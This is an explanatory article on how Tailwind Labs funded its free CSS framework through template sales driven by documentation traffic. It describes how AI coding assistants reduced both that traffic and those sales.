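# Tailwind Labs and AI coding assistants: how a free CSS framework lost the sales that paid for it

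## What Tailwind CSS and Tailwind Labs are

Tailwind CSS is a free framework for styling web pages, and Tailwind Labs is the small Canadian company that maintains it. The company paid its programmers by selling page templates and ready-made components to people who came to its website to read the framework's documentation. On 7 January 2026 its chief executive, Adam Wathan, wrote on the code-hosting site GitHub that the framework was more popular than ever, but that traffic to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the statement on his blog. Wathan had laid off three of his four engineers the day before, and he blamed AI.

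In November 2022, Tailwind Weekly's *Tailwind CSS is now the most popular CSS framework on NPM* reported 4.5 million weekly downloads of the framework from NPM, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. By September 2026 the figure was over 110 million, according to Wathan's *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*. That is about 24 times as many, but the number of developers surely grew by much less, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Tailwind CSS was also the most used framework of its type in the 2025 State of CSS survey, with 51% of respondents using it, according to BetaKit's Josh Scott (2026) in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*.

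### One button, written twice

A web page reaches the browser as HTML, which holds the text and its structure, and CSS (Cascading Style Sheets), which controls how the page looks. MDN's *What is CSS?*, a tutorial for beginners, describes CSS as a language of rules. Each rule starts with a selector, which picks out elements of the page, and then lists properties with their values. A rule with the selector "h1" and the line "color: red" turns the main heading red.

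Suppose a page needs a "Save changes" button with white, semi-bold text on black, rounded corners, some space around the words, and an underline when the pointer passes over it. In ordinary CSS the developer invents a name for the button, writes that name into the HTML, and describes the button's look in a stylesheet:

```html
<button class="save-button">Save changes</button>
```

```css
.save-button {
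  padding: 0.5rem 1rem;
  border-radius: 0.5rem;
  background-color: black;
  color: white;
  font-weight: 600;
}
.save-button:hover {
  text-decoration: underline;
}
```

With Tailwind CSS the developer writes no stylesheet for the button. The HTML carries everything:

```html
<button class="px-4 py-2 rounded-lg bg-black text-white font-semibold hover:underline">
  Save changes
</button>
```

Each of those short names is a utility class that applies one styling rule. "px-4" sets the space to the left and right of the words, and "py-2" sets the space above and below. Each unit in the number is a quarter of a rem (the page's base text size, usually 16 pixels), so "px-4" is 1rem, the same as in the stylesheet. According to Tailwind CSS's *Styling with utility classes*, the framework scans a project's files for anything that could be a class name and generates CSS only for the classes it finds.

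Most web developers had learned to keep structure and styling apart, so a long string of abbreviations inside the HTML looks wrong to them at first. Even an older page of the official documentation, Tailwind CSS's *Utility-First*, calls the result "kind of ugly". But developers don't have to think up names like "save-button", and changing the classes on one element cannot break another page that shares a stylesheet. Because the styling is in the HTML, they can also copy a piece of one project into another without changing how it looks. This lets a company sell a finished design as a block of text.

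The drawback of the method is that developers have to learn a second set of names on top of CSS's own. Even in plain CSS, according to MDN, beginners will remember some values quickly and need to look up others. In the Tailwind CSS documentation, the reference table for padding alone lists eleven prefixes ("p", "px", "py", "pt" and so on) in four forms each. The padding names follow a pattern, but others are harder to guess. When the CSS author Ahmad Shadeed first used the framework, he wanted the effect of "align-items: center" and tried "align-center", which did nothing. He found in the documentation that the right class was "items-center", and that "align-middle" controlled a different property, vertical alignment.

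Lookups like this one sent developers to the company's website. A programmer who was just starting out wrote The Valley of Code's *Tailwind cheat sheet* because he was "constantly referencing the Tailwind docs" to find a particular class. Shadeed, despite his complaints, thought experienced developers would adapt easily. Newcomers therefore probably used the documentation most, and they were also the least likely to have heard that the company sold anything.

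### A licence that asks for no money

None of those readers needed to pay, because Tailwind CSS carries the MIT licence, a short, permissive standard text. The version in the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* gives anyone who obtains the software free permission to use, copy, modify, distribute and sell it. The one condition is that copies of the software, or substantial portions of it, keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The software comes with no warranty.

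A business can therefore build a commercial product on Tailwind CSS and owe Tailwind Labs nothing. Wathan names ChatGPT, X, Cloudflare, Reddit and Shopify among the products and companies that use the framework, but installs bring in no revenue by themselves. The company sold templates and components as separate products under separate terms, and it depended on those sales.

### The people, and where the figures come from

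Tailwind began as stylesheets for another project. In a 2020 history of the framework, Wathan recalls taking a week off work to build Digest, a link-sharing site he had described to his friend Steve Schoger in 2015. He spent most of the week on the styling. The two abandoned the site, but Wathan kept copying its stylesheets into new projects, at least four or five in all. He noticed that the styles for whole buttons and cards never suited the next design, while the small classes for spacing and alignment always did. When he later broadcast his programming sessions for another product, viewers kept asking what CSS framework he was using. He told OfferZen, which makes documentaries about programming tools, that their reaction was "I've never seen this before".

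Wathan then turned the classes into a general framework with another friend, Jonathan Reinink, who was redesigning his own software product and wanted to try them. Their two projects looked quite different, so they had to remove anything that suited only one. They finished the first release on Halloween night 2017. Schoger, a designer, became Wathan's business partner in Tailwind Labs, and Reinink later joined the company.

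Tailwind Labs had eight people at its biggest, Wathan said on the *Startups for the Rest of Us* podcast episode *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?* After the layoffs it had about five, by his rough count on the *Pragmatic AI* podcast episode *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*. He also explained there that the company was bootstrapped, meaning that it had raised no venture capital. It had to cover its wages from sales, whereas a start-up with investors' money can run at a loss for years while it looks for a new product.

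Tailwind Labs was private and did not have to publish accounts, so its traffic and revenue figures come from Wathan himself. He rounds them, putting the fall in traffic at "about" 40% and the fall in revenue at "close to" 80%. In his GitHub statement, he measured the traffic decline from early 2023 but gave no starting point for revenue. On Startups for the Rest of Us, he said revenue peaked at the beginning of 2023, so the two figures probably cover the same three years. The host of that episode, Rob Walling, remembered the fall from the peak as "maybe 70%", and Wathan did not correct him. The direction and rough size of the decline are not in doubt, but the figures are too imprecise for calculations where a few percentage points matter.

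### The documentation funnel

Marketers call the steps between first contact and a purchase a "funnel" because fewer people remain at each step. Tailwind Labs' funnel started with its documentation. Developers came to look up a class, noticed on the same site that the company sold finished designs, and sometimes bought them. The share of visitors who buy is the conversion rate. The Business Development Bank of Canada's *Conversion rate* defines it as the number of completed actions, here purchases, divided by the total number of visitors. If 100,000 people visit and 1,000 buy, the rate is 1%.

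Revenue from such a funnel is the number of visitors times the conversion rate times the average price. (The 1% is an invented figure.) If the conversion rate and price hold steady, losing 40% of visitors reduces revenue by 40%. Wathan reported a revenue loss about twice that large, so the average visit must also have brought in much less money than before.

In the statement that Willison reproduced, Wathan calls the documentation "the only way" people find out about the paid products. Taken literally, that is too strong, because Shadeed's article discusses the company's paid components by name and readers could have learned of them there. It is more believable that most customers came through the documentation. Wathan repeated the claim on both podcasts, where he called the website the company's distribution. He had no other channel of similar size when developers stopped coming.

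### Chatbots, completion and agents

Developers increasingly asked AI coding assistants their questions. These tools use language models to answer programming questions or write code, and some leave more work to the developer than others.

With a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which opened to the public in November 2022, the developer describes the button in a conversation window, receives the classes or the complete HTML, and pastes them into the project. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers use chatbots in place of question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, for tasks from fixing errors to explaining documentation.

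With editor completion, developers get code suggestions without asking a question. GitHub Copilot, the best-known example, reads the code around the cursor and proposes the next words or lines as the developer types. A developer who starts writing a button sees plausible utility classes and can press a key to accept them.

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, takes over more of the job. Given a task in plain language, it edits files throughout the project, runs commands, reads the results and tries again. It can also fetch a documentation page itself, in which case no person sees what else is on the site. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate category for browser-based builders such as Lovable and v0, which let people who cannot program generate a whole web application from a description. These builders affect the funnel in the same way as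 agents, and Chen and colleagues list one of them, Replit, as an agent.

Brand names don't reliably show which kind of assistant a developer is using. In the comparison Chen and colleagues published in July 2025, Copilot and the code editor Cursor could not act on their own. *Agentic Education* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Copilot had an agent mode and Cursor had become a full agentic environment.

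The order in which the tools arrived matters more for Tailwind Labs. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) dates inline suggestions to 2021–2023 and agents to 2025 onward, while Michels and colleagues place the turn to agents in 2024–2025. For an experiment in the spring of 2025, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 students who used Copilot every week, and none had ever worked with a coding agent. The sample is small, but it fits those dates. Tailwind Labs' revenue had by then been falling for two years, so any part AI played in the early decline came mostly from chatbots and editor completion.

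## 2017 to early 2023: how free documentation sold paid templates

Wathan released Tailwind CSS to advertise another product, not to make money from it. In 2017 he and Schoger were building KiteTail, a checkout service for people who sell books and courses online. This was the product in the broadcasts that drew so many questions about his CSS, so he gave the styles away to promote it. He chose the name Tailwind to match, as he told the podcaster Drew Bragg in *Episode 48* of *Code and the Coding Coders who Code it*. The partners later gave up on KiteTail too, but kept Tailwind CSS.

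### A book, then a component library

The first money came from teaching. In a question-and-answer session on Indie Hackers, a forum for people who run small software businesses, Wathan said that he had left his job in 2016 after his first book brought in $61,392 in a week, and that a later course on software testing made more than $1 million (Wathan, 2022, *I'm Adam Wathan, I created Tailwind CSS*). In December 2018 he and Schoger released *Refactoring UI*, a book on interface design. They had spent the previous two years building an audience for Schoger on Twitter, where he started with almost no followers. Some of the short design tips they posted took two weeks of nearly full-time work.

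*Refactoring UI* sold well enough that Wathan dropped a software start-up he had planned with a friend. He went full-time on Tailwind CSS in January 2019 and released version 1.0 on 13 May. He did not yet know what the business would sell, and in his history of the framework he described the options as "Themes, UI kits, courses, something!" Two precedents were Bootstrap, an older CSS framework with its own theme store, and ThemeForest, a large marketplace for website designs.

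He and Schoger settled on a gallery of finished components that developers could copy, and they restarted the project from scratch about three times. People wrote every week offering to pay for whatever existed so far. On 26 February 2020 the partners opened early access to Tailwind UI, with just over 150 examples.

Wathan wrote in his review of 2020 that Tailwind UI made $400,000 on its first day. A forum post, *Adam Wathan just made $500k in 3 days from his new product* (2020), linked to his tweet with the three-day total. The launch prices were $149 for half the library and $249 for all of it, so $500,000 means roughly 2,000 to 3,400 buyers. After about five months, Tailwind UI had made close to $2 million. In *Tailwind CSS* (2020), a short note on Wathan's history, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason wrote that the story challenged his assumptions about what kinds of developer business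 were possible.

Wathan was used to big launches, but Tailwind UI's sales over the rest of the year surprised him. Sales of his earlier products had never recovered after the first rush, while sales of Tailwind UI dipped and then slowly rose, which he called "a first for anything I've ever released". He credited the Tailwind CSS documentation, which kept bringing in people who had not been part of his audience at launch.

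By the end of 2020 the company was "reliably doing mid-seven figures per year", or very roughly $5 million. Wathan's other figures are consistent with that. Excluding its first three days, Tailwind UI made about $1.5 million in five months, a pace of $3.6 million a year, and *Refactoring UI* added about $600,000 in 2020. The company hired its first four employees that year. In September 2022 Wathan told Indie Hackers that Tailwind UI was making "seven figures per year and growing", and that the team had grown to seven people.

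### What a buyer got, and at what price

Tailwind UI began with two packs of components. The Marketing pack was for public websites and included page banners, pricing tables, newsletter forms and footers. The Application UI pack was for the screens inside an application, with form layouts, data tables and dialog boxes. A third pack, Ecommerce, followed before the summer of 2022 with product pages, shopping carts and checkout forms. Customers copied a component's code into their own project and changed it as they liked.

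At first that code was plain HTML. In 2021 the company added versions for React and Vue, two popular JavaScript tools for building interfaces. Wathan announced them in *Tailwind UI: Now with React + Vue support*, having written a few months earlier that they would open up a huge new part of the market.

In *Tailwind UI: Site templates and all-access*, Wathan (2022) then introduced five templates for whole websites on 23 June 2022: a documentation site, a page for selling an e-book or course, a software company's marketing site, a conference site and a podcast site. He also began selling "all-access" that day, a single purchase that covered every component pack and template, including future ones.

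The last large addition, Catalyst, arrived after the best years. It is a kit of React components, such as buttons, tables and menus, that customers download as a ZIP file and use as the base of their own component system. Wathan offered all-access customers a preview in *Introducing Catalyst*, and Tailwind CSS's *Latest Updates* dates the announcement to 20 December 2023.

A licence covered unlimited projects, including websites for clients, according to Tailwind UI's February 2025 sales page. Customers could not resell the components as a theme or put them into a website builder. They could ask for a refund within 30 days. The company did not offer technical support, so an extra customer cost it very little.

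| Date | What the buyer got | One payment, before tax | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Half of the component library | $149 | *Adam Wathan just made $500k in 3 days from his new product* |
| March 2020 | The whole component library | $249 | *Adam Wathan just made $500k in 3 days from his new product* |
| June 2022 | One website template | $99 | Wathan |
| June 2022 | All-access | $299 | Wathan |
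| February 2025 | All-access for one person | $299 | Tailwind UI |
| February 2025 | All-access for a team of up to 25 | $979 | Tailwind UI |
| March 2026 | Catalyst alone | $149 | Tailwind CSS |
| April 2026 | One component pack, for students and people on low incomes | $59 | Tailwind CSS |
| May 2026 | One component pack | $149 | Tailwind CSS |
| May 2026 | Everything, for one person or a team of up to 25 | $299 or $979 | Tailwind CSS |

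The price for one person to buy everything rose by only $50 between 2020 and 2026. Over the same period, the library grew from about 150 examples to more than 500, and buyers also got a dozen templates and Catalyst.

### From a class name to a purchase

A freelance programmer building a client's booking site in 2021 might forget how to round the corners of a box and search for "tailwind rounded corners". The search leads to the Tailwind CSS documentation, which has a page for nearly every CSS property. The programmer copies "rounded-lg" and leaves. Over a few months, the programmer might make dozens of these visits, and each is another chance to notice that the company also sells finished designs.

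The programmer follows the link to Tailwind UI and looks through the previews, some of which are free to use, but buys nothing until the client wants a pricing page. The programmer is not a designer and would need most of a day to make a presentable one, while the Marketing pack costs $149 and has several ready. A commenter on the 2020 forum post valued an experienced developer's time at $100 an hour. At that rate, the pack pays for itself if it saves an hour and a half. The programmer buys it, pastes in a pricing table, and can use the pack again for the next client.

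Almost everyone who visited Tailwind's documentation came to look up a class name rather than to buy something, and they kept returning because they forgot the names. An advertiser has to pay again to reach the same person, but Tailwind Labs got these repeat visits for the cost of maintaining good documentation. On Indie Hackers, Wathan called the documentation some of the company's most important marketing and said he expected work on it to bring a far better return than a Facebook advertisement.

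The company's other ways to reach people were small or worked only occasionally. Wathan's mailing list and Twitter followers mattered at launch, when one forum member bought Tailwind UI "the minute it was in my inbox", but most of those people had already heard of him. By September 2022 he was tweeting less, sending newsletters irregularly and worrying that the company was "coasting". He had stopped holding Black Friday sales, and he turned down every partnership he was offered. Tailwind Weekly, a newsletter about the framework, recommended the Ecommerce pack but had only about 1,500 subscribers.

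Until March 2025, a search was more likely to lead buyers to the paid components through the documentation than directly. Someone who searches for "Tailwind navbar" wants a navigation bar, the row of links at the top of a page, and Tailwind UI had several for sale. But the company sold them from a separate web address, which did not benefit from the main site's standing with search engines. Wathan told Bragg that ending this split was one reason for the March 2025 redesign.

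Tailwind Labs had no place to mention its products in the framework itself, because developers install it with a typed command and it runs inside their project without showing them a page. A developer who never opened the documentation could use Tailwind CSS for years without learning that the company sold anything.

### Visits, conversion rate and price

Written as a formula, the income from this funnel is:

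**revenue = visits × conversion rate × average price**

Tailwind Labs has not published its documentation traffic or its conversion rate, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the documentation gets 2,000,000 visits a month, one visit in 2,000 (0.05%) leads to a purchase, and the average customer pays $200. That makes 1,000 sales and $200,000 in revenue a month, or 10 cents per visit. The conversion rate is per visit rather than per person because the same developer may come back many times before buying.

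Changing one of the three numbers often changes another. A higher price usually lowers the conversion rate, and the seller has to guess by how much. One commenter on the 2020 forum post calculated that 3,000 customers would bring in $15,000 at $5 each but $450,000 at $150 each. Another replied that a $5 product would surely find far more than 3,000 customers.

Wathan seems to have guessed well in the summer of 2022. The company had been selling packs one at a time and then offering their owners the next one. After it switched to all-access, the business doubled within a year, according to Hackers Incorporated's *Lifetime pricing is underrated* (2023), the notes to an April 2023 episode of the podcast he hosted with another software founder, Ben Orenstein. In the invented example, revenue would double to $400,000 if visits stayed the same, the average payment rose from $200 to $300, and the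 conversion rate rose by a third, to about 0.067%.

The pricing probably does not fully explain the sales. The templates were new, the framework was still gaining users, and customers who owned one pack had a reason to upgrade. Income from those upgrades would end once they had all done so.

Improving the free framework attracted more users, who needed the documentation, and some of them became customers. In his 2020 review, Wathan wrote that improving the open-source software and teaching people to use it had been the most effective way to grow the business. But by January 2026, Wathan saw "no correlation" between making Tailwind CSS easier to use and being able to pay for its development, according to the statement Willison reproduced.

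### Every month needs new buyers

A customer who buys a one-time licence pays only once. In another invented example, 10,000 developers start using Tailwind CSS each month, and 5% of them go on to buy a $300 licence. The company makes 500 sales a month and takes in $150,000. After three years it has 18,000 customers and has collected $5.4 million, but none of those customers owes it anything the next month.

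If the number of developers who start using the framework drops to 5,000 a month, because most of the people who might want it already have it, revenue falls by half, to $75,000. The total number of users is still higher than ever and rising. But income from one-time licences depends on how quickly new users arrive, regardless of how many there already are, so a company with salaries to pay every month can lose money while use of its free product keeps growing.

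Revenue per visit also falls as more visitors already own a licence. They still open the documentation to look up class names, but they have nothing left to buy. A growing share of the traffic therefore cannot produce a sale, even if newcomers are as willing to pay as ever.

Someone who had bought the first two packs could still buy the Ecommerce pack, but an all-access customer had nothing left to buy. The company also gave all-access for free to people who already owned everything in the library, so its most enthusiastic customers got the Catalyst kit at no extra charge when it came out. Catalyst could earn money only from people who did not yet have all-access.

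None of this was a problem while traffic was strong. If about as many new people arrive each month as the month before, sales stay about the same, and the income is almost as steady as a salary. Wathan and Orenstein titled one part of their 2023 episode "The myth of starting from zero every month". That was a fair description of a business with steady traffic, but there was no guarantee that the traffic would last.

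### Individuals paid and large companies did not

Most customers were individuals who bought Tailwind UI for side projects. In Bragg's interview, Wathan called this a "weird reverse business" because the organisations that relied most on the framework were the least likely to pay. Large companies have little use for ready-made components because their designers create a design system, a shared set of components and rules that gives all of a company's products the same look. Wathan's examples were OpenAI and Shopify, which used the free framework and did not need the paid library.

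The comments from launch week in 2020 show who did need it. One buyer was tired of hunting for designs to copy and planned to hire a designer only if a project succeeded. Another had not yet tried the components but was glad to support the free framework. A sceptic objected that sites built from the library would all look alike and that developers would still have to write all the back-end code. Neither problem was very serious for someone working alone on an untested idea.

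The company sold to teams, but at prices a large firm would hardly notice. In 2025, a licence for up to 25 people cost $979, or about $39 a head for a full team. The sales page advised bigger companies to buy one licence for each team, so a firm with 1,000 developers would have needed 40 licences, for a single payment of $39,160. Its yearly wage bill for those developers might be over $100 million.

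Tailwind Labs had no large contracts, so it needed thousands of small sales a year. Its documentation was the only place it could find that many new customers.

### Why Wathan refused subscriptions

Other people saw the weakness early. In January 2021 the newsletter Small Tech Business (2021) proposed an annual fee for updates, modelled on the pricing of the programming-tool company JetBrains. Customers would keep what they had already paid for, and pay again each year only if they wanted the newest components. During the Indie Hackers session in September 2022, a customer asked whether there was "truly a never ending number of new developers", but Wathan did not reply.

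He had given some of his reasons when he launched all-access that June. He wanted people to study the templates as examples of good code, without having to choose which lessons they could afford. He also didn't want each template to have to earn back its cost, which would have limited the company to designs with mass appeal. He compared the package to a music festival in France. He wouldn't have driven 90 minutes to see most of the bands on their own, but he bought a plane ticket to Paris to see them all together. These are good reasons to sell everything together, but they don't explain why customers should pay only once, since a subscription could have opened the same catalogue.

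The notes for the April 2023 podcast list the "death of the impulse purchase" as a drawback of subscription pricing, along with the "brutality" of churn, the rate at which subscribers cancel. Someone with a weekend project may pay $299 on a whim but hesitate over a yearly charge. Publishers of courses and designs also have to keep producing new material to retain subscribers. Orenstein knew this from running Upcase, a subscription training site whose growth had stalled. Wathan got the idea for his templates from Upcase, because subscribers could read the site's own source code.

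The two hosts also argued that a one-time price can bring in more per customer than a subscription. If a hypothetical service costs $25 a month and its typical customer cancels after six months, that customer has paid $150, about half the price of all-access. Customers are especially likely to cancel a subscription to components early, because the code they have copied keeps working. On Startups for the Rest of Us in 2026, Wathan recalled expecting people to subscribe, download everything and cancel, then come back six months later for one month to collect whatever was new.

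Another of Wathan's reasons was that he did not expect Tailwind CSS to stay popular. Developers' tools go in and out of fashion, and he wanted to save as much profit as possible while this one was in demand. The founders did very well while demand lasted, but the plan helped the company less, because it would still have wages to pay when demand fell. In 2026, Wathan still doubted that subscriptions would have changed the outcome.

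Another heading in the April 2023 notes was "What about when you run out of new customers?" Wathan later said that revenue had already peaked at the beginning of that year. He recalled that few companies sold competing components at the time, free alternatives were scarce and AI had not yet had any effect, though ChatGPT had been open to the public since November 2022. Developers had been switching to Tailwind CSS from other tools for years, and he thought nearly all of them had heard of it by then.

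## 2023 to 2025: how AI assistants replaced both the visit and the purchase

On Pragmatic AI, Wathan described two problems that "stack on top of each other". Developers who ask an AI coding assistant their questions stop visiting the documentation, so fewer learn that Tailwind Labs sells anything. The resulting loss of sales is the discovery effect. The replacement effect is the loss of sales to developers who know about the paid components but have an assistant make the page instead.

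In the funnel formula, the discovery effect lowers the number of visits and the replacement effect lowers the conversion rate. A company can look for the missing visitors elsewhere, and in The Panel's podcast episode *I've changed my mind on AI coding* (June 2025), Wathan said he thought having an audience of one's own would be more important than ever. But a bigger audience does little to raise the conversion rate when people have seen the product and no longer need it.

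A single lost sale can also involve both effects. Someone who asks a coding agent for an entire website never opens the documentation, and probably wouldn't have bought a template even if they had. Adding up the sales lost to each effect would count that sale twice.

### Looking up a class name

Suppose a developer in 2022 wants long article titles to stop at the edge of their box and end in three dots instead of spilling onto a second line. Plain CSS needs three properties for this. Tailwind CSS has one utility class, "truncate", but a newcomer is unlikely to guess it. The developer searches the web, opens a page of the documentation and copies the class. The visit gives Tailwind Labs another chance to show its paid components.

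An AI assistant suggests the class in the editor or in a chat reply. A developer with a coding agent may never wonder which class to use. They ask the agent to "tidy up the article list", and it includes "truncate" in its changes. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* points out that developers who get their answer in the editor never visit the site.

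The number of lost visits is uncertain. On an earlier 2025 episode of The Panel, Wathan said the company's website got about 10 million visitors a month. If that was already 40% below the peak, the site had fallen from about 17 million visits a month, a loss of about 7 million. But traffic may not have fallen that far by then. In the same conversation, host Brian Casel summed up the situation as rising traffic and falling conversions, and Wathan agreed about the conversions without disputing the traffic. Episode notes from late June described traffic as down.

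AI assistants occasionally lead someone to Tailwind's documentation. The developer behind jarv.is noticed that AI tools "love Tailwind", wanted to know why, and tried the framework on a personal website. The developer then read the documentation and called it some of the best they had ever seen. But this developer had set out to study the tool, while someone who only wants the titles to fit has no reason to read further once they fit.

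### Making a pricing page

The freelance programmer of 2021 paid $149 for the Marketing pack because a client wanted a pricing page. In 2025 the same programmer can ask an assistant for "a pricing section with three plans" and get a file in which each plan looks roughly like this:

```html
<div class="rounded-2xl border border-gray-200 p-8">
  <h3 class="text-lg font-semibold text-gray-900">Team</h3>
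  <p class="mt-4 text-4xl font-bold">$29 a month</p>
  <ul class="mt-6 space-y-2 text-sm text-gray-600">
    <li>Up to 10 people</li>
    <li>Unlimited projects</li>
  </ul>
  <a href="/signup" class="mt-8 block rounded-lg bg-indigo-500 px-4 py-2 text-center text-white">
    Choose Team
  </a>
</div>
```

The Marketing pack contained the same sort of code. Tailwind Labs could sell it for $149 because programmers would have needed most of a day to write the code themselves, but with an assistant they need only a few minutes. Even a programmer who knows and admires the paid library may no longer buy it.

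Utility classes had let the company sell a finished design as a block of text, which is also what language models produce. *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models* (Gooding, 2026) quotes a GitHub commenter who thought that a text product with so little to configure was the easiest kind to automate.

The early tools were less of a threat. v0, a page generator from the hosting company Vercel, was still in private beta when Bohn (2023) reviewed it in *v0* that November. A user could type "user profile" and get a few designs in React and Tailwind CSS. Bohn recommended it for skeletons and first drafts that a developer would then modify. By June 2025 Wathan was calling v0 a competitor, though he also used it himself. When a decorative graph would not export cleanly from a design program, he pasted in a screenshot and had v0 build a small tool with sliders for redrawing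 the graph, which he expected to need only once.

Generated designs have faults that a paid library avoids. daisyUI's *AI Tailwind code generator* gives the example of a model that is asked for a "blue button" and produces one with 31 utility classes. The code is valid, but the next button will have a slightly different list, and soon no two buttons in the project match. The fault is real, though daisyUI has a reason to emphasize it because it makes a component library with short names for such elements. Wathan saw another advantage for his own product, saying in June 2025 that people who don't quite know what they want may find it easier to browse good designs than to describe one to an AI from a blank page.

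That helps with customers who care a lot about design. But most of the company's customers were individuals with side projects, and many of them only needed a presentable page.

Indigo buttons like the one in the example are common. According to devtake, Wathan posted a mock apology in August 2025 for making every button in Tailwind UI indigo five years earlier, since AI-generated interfaces had all turned indigo too. The joke may be partly true, because customers who publish a page built from Tailwind UI also publish its HTML, and anyone collecting training data from the public web could pick up the components' code. How much any model learned from that code is unknown.

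*Tailwind and slop apps* (Douglas, 2026) shows the resulting sameness. Douglas opened a few AI-made products announced on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and the first four all had variants of one Tailwind front page. His screenshots of three of them include nearly interchangeable price cards. He considers the look a sign of a rushed product. In 2020, a sceptic had objected that sites built from Tailwind UI would all look alike, but at that time people had to pay for the look.

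### Where an assistant gets the class names

An assistant can write most Tailwind code without opening a web page because its language model was trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection that includes a lot of public code. In that code, "flex items-center" is often followed by "justify-between" or a "gap" class, so the model learns these combinations the same way it learns common English phrases.

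What a model learns this way goes out of date. Version 4 of Tailwind CSS, which came out in early 2025, moved a project's settings from a JavaScript file into its CSS. A model trained mostly on older projects tends to write the old file. Developers can correct this with instructions that the agent reads before it starts. For example, *shadcn-tailwind* from skills.sh is a ready-made set of rules for version 4, including one against creating the old settings file. A developer who installs it can skip the documentation that explains the change.

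An agent also reads the project it is working on. If the existing buttons have "rounded-lg px-4 py-2", it will probably give a new one the same classes. Wathan said he puts space above elements rather than below them, and when the editor Cursor did the opposite, he wrote the preference into a rules file that the agent reads so that he wouldn't have to repeat it.

If neither source is enough, the agent can fetch a page of the documentation, but the developer does not see any link to Tailwind Plus on it. In June 2025, people were already asking Wathan for an llms.txt version of the documentation, and he hesitated. He pictured a plain file in the developer's editor, with nowhere to mention a product for sale.

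### Why models write Tailwind so readily

With ordinary CSS, a model has to keep two files consistent. For the "Save changes" button, it has to invent the name "save-button" and write it in both the HTML and the stylesheet. If the names differ, the button appears unstyled. With utility classes, the model writes the button and its styling in one place and doesn't have to invent a name. StyleStats gives this as a main reason why v0, Lovable, Replit's agent and other tools independently settled on Tailwind CSS.

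Tailwind's class names are also regular. A model that has seen "px-4" and "py-2" many times will rarely get "px-6" wrong. In ordinary CSS, each project has its own names, and a model working on a large stylesheet may miss the existing rule it needs and write a new one. One commenter on Hacker News argued in May 2026 that Tailwind suits language models because its set of classes is so restricted. But the commenter's own project had 10,000 lines of AI-written CSS on top of Tailwind, and the commenter had no idea how to fix it.

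Popularity adds to this. The more public code uses Tailwind CSS, the more examples of it a model is trained on, and the code the model then writes increases the number of examples.

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) is the best measurement of how often an AI coding assistant picks Tailwind unprompted. Ong and Vikati gave Anthropic's coding agent open requests that named no tool, in four new projects, and recorded what it picked. The agent chose Tailwind CSS in 52 (68%) of the 76 answers about styling with a clear choice. It used custom CSS in 13 and CSS Modules, which keep ordinary stylesheets from interfering with each other, in 10.

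How often the models chose Tailwind CSS depended heavily on the project. On their page about Tailwind, Ong and Vikati report that the three models they tested chose it in 87% to 100% of answers for a project built with Next.js, a popular tool for React websites, but in only 27% to 67% for a simpler React project. In one Next.js answer, the agent explained that Tailwind was "already in your Next.js setup", so part of the apparent preference comes from agents keeping what they find. Each percentage is based on at most 15 answers, and the researchers could not tell whether the models favour Tailwind because it works well or because they saw it so often in training.

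The company behind an app builder can choose one set of tools and test its product with that, because its users describe an application and don't care how it is styled. v0's set includes Tailwind CSS and shadcn/ui, and SheCodes advises developers to have both in their project before they use v0's code. The effect of such choices appears in finished applications. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that 96% of applications made largely by prompting an AI were web applications, and that React, Vite, Tailwind CSS and shadcn/ui were the predominant technologies.

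These defaults gave Tailwind Labs more users but no customers. shadcn/ui is a free collection of components, styled with Tailwind CSS, that developers copy into their own projects. It does much of what Tailwind UI did, and Ong and Vikati's agent chose it in 64 of 71 answers about interface components. The published breakdown does not list Tailwind Plus by name. A developer who leaves the choice to an agent therefore gets the free framework and free components, and may never hear of a paid alternative.

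### Whether developers stopped looking things up

Wathan's traffic figures are the only direct evidence that people stopped reading the Tailwind CSS documentation. For developers in general, the best record is Stack Overflow. Every question there has a date, so researchers can compare how many were asked before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

*An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) reports that before then, users posted 240,000 to 280,000 new questions a month. The count began to fall in February 2023 and stayed below 180,000 from April, a drop of at least a quarter within months. The raw numbers don't show how much of the drop ChatGPT caused, because interest in such sites could have been fading anyway.

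Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) by comparing the site with four others where ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. Two were Russian-language and Chinese-language counterparts of Stack Overflow, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. The other two were for mathematics, which early versions of ChatGPT did badly. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow over the same weeks. If posts had fallen 20% on Stack Overflow and 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be a drop of roughly 15 points.

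By this measure, ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6%. The researchers' 2024 version put the reduction at about 25% within six months. The estimate depends on the assumption that all five sites would otherwise have followed similar trends, but such a large drop so soon after ChatGPT's release is hard to explain another way.

Basic questions on Stack Overflow declined fastest after generative AI arrived. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) sorted the site's questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. Basic questions averaged 33.5% of the total before generative AI and about 6.7% three years later. Intermediate questions fell from 53% to 35%, which leaves advanced ones at about 58%, up from 13%. The total also shrank a great deal, so the number of basic questions fell by more than four fifths.

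By 2026 Stack Overflow had become a much smaller site, mostly for hard problems. Wathan recalled a widely shared chart that showed its traffic back at its launch level. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) warns researchers that, if the decline continues, the people still posting may be an increasingly expert and unrepresentative group. For Tailwind Labs, the disappearance of basic questions is the most relevant change, because newcomers with questions like "Which class cuts off a long title?" were its most likely future customers.

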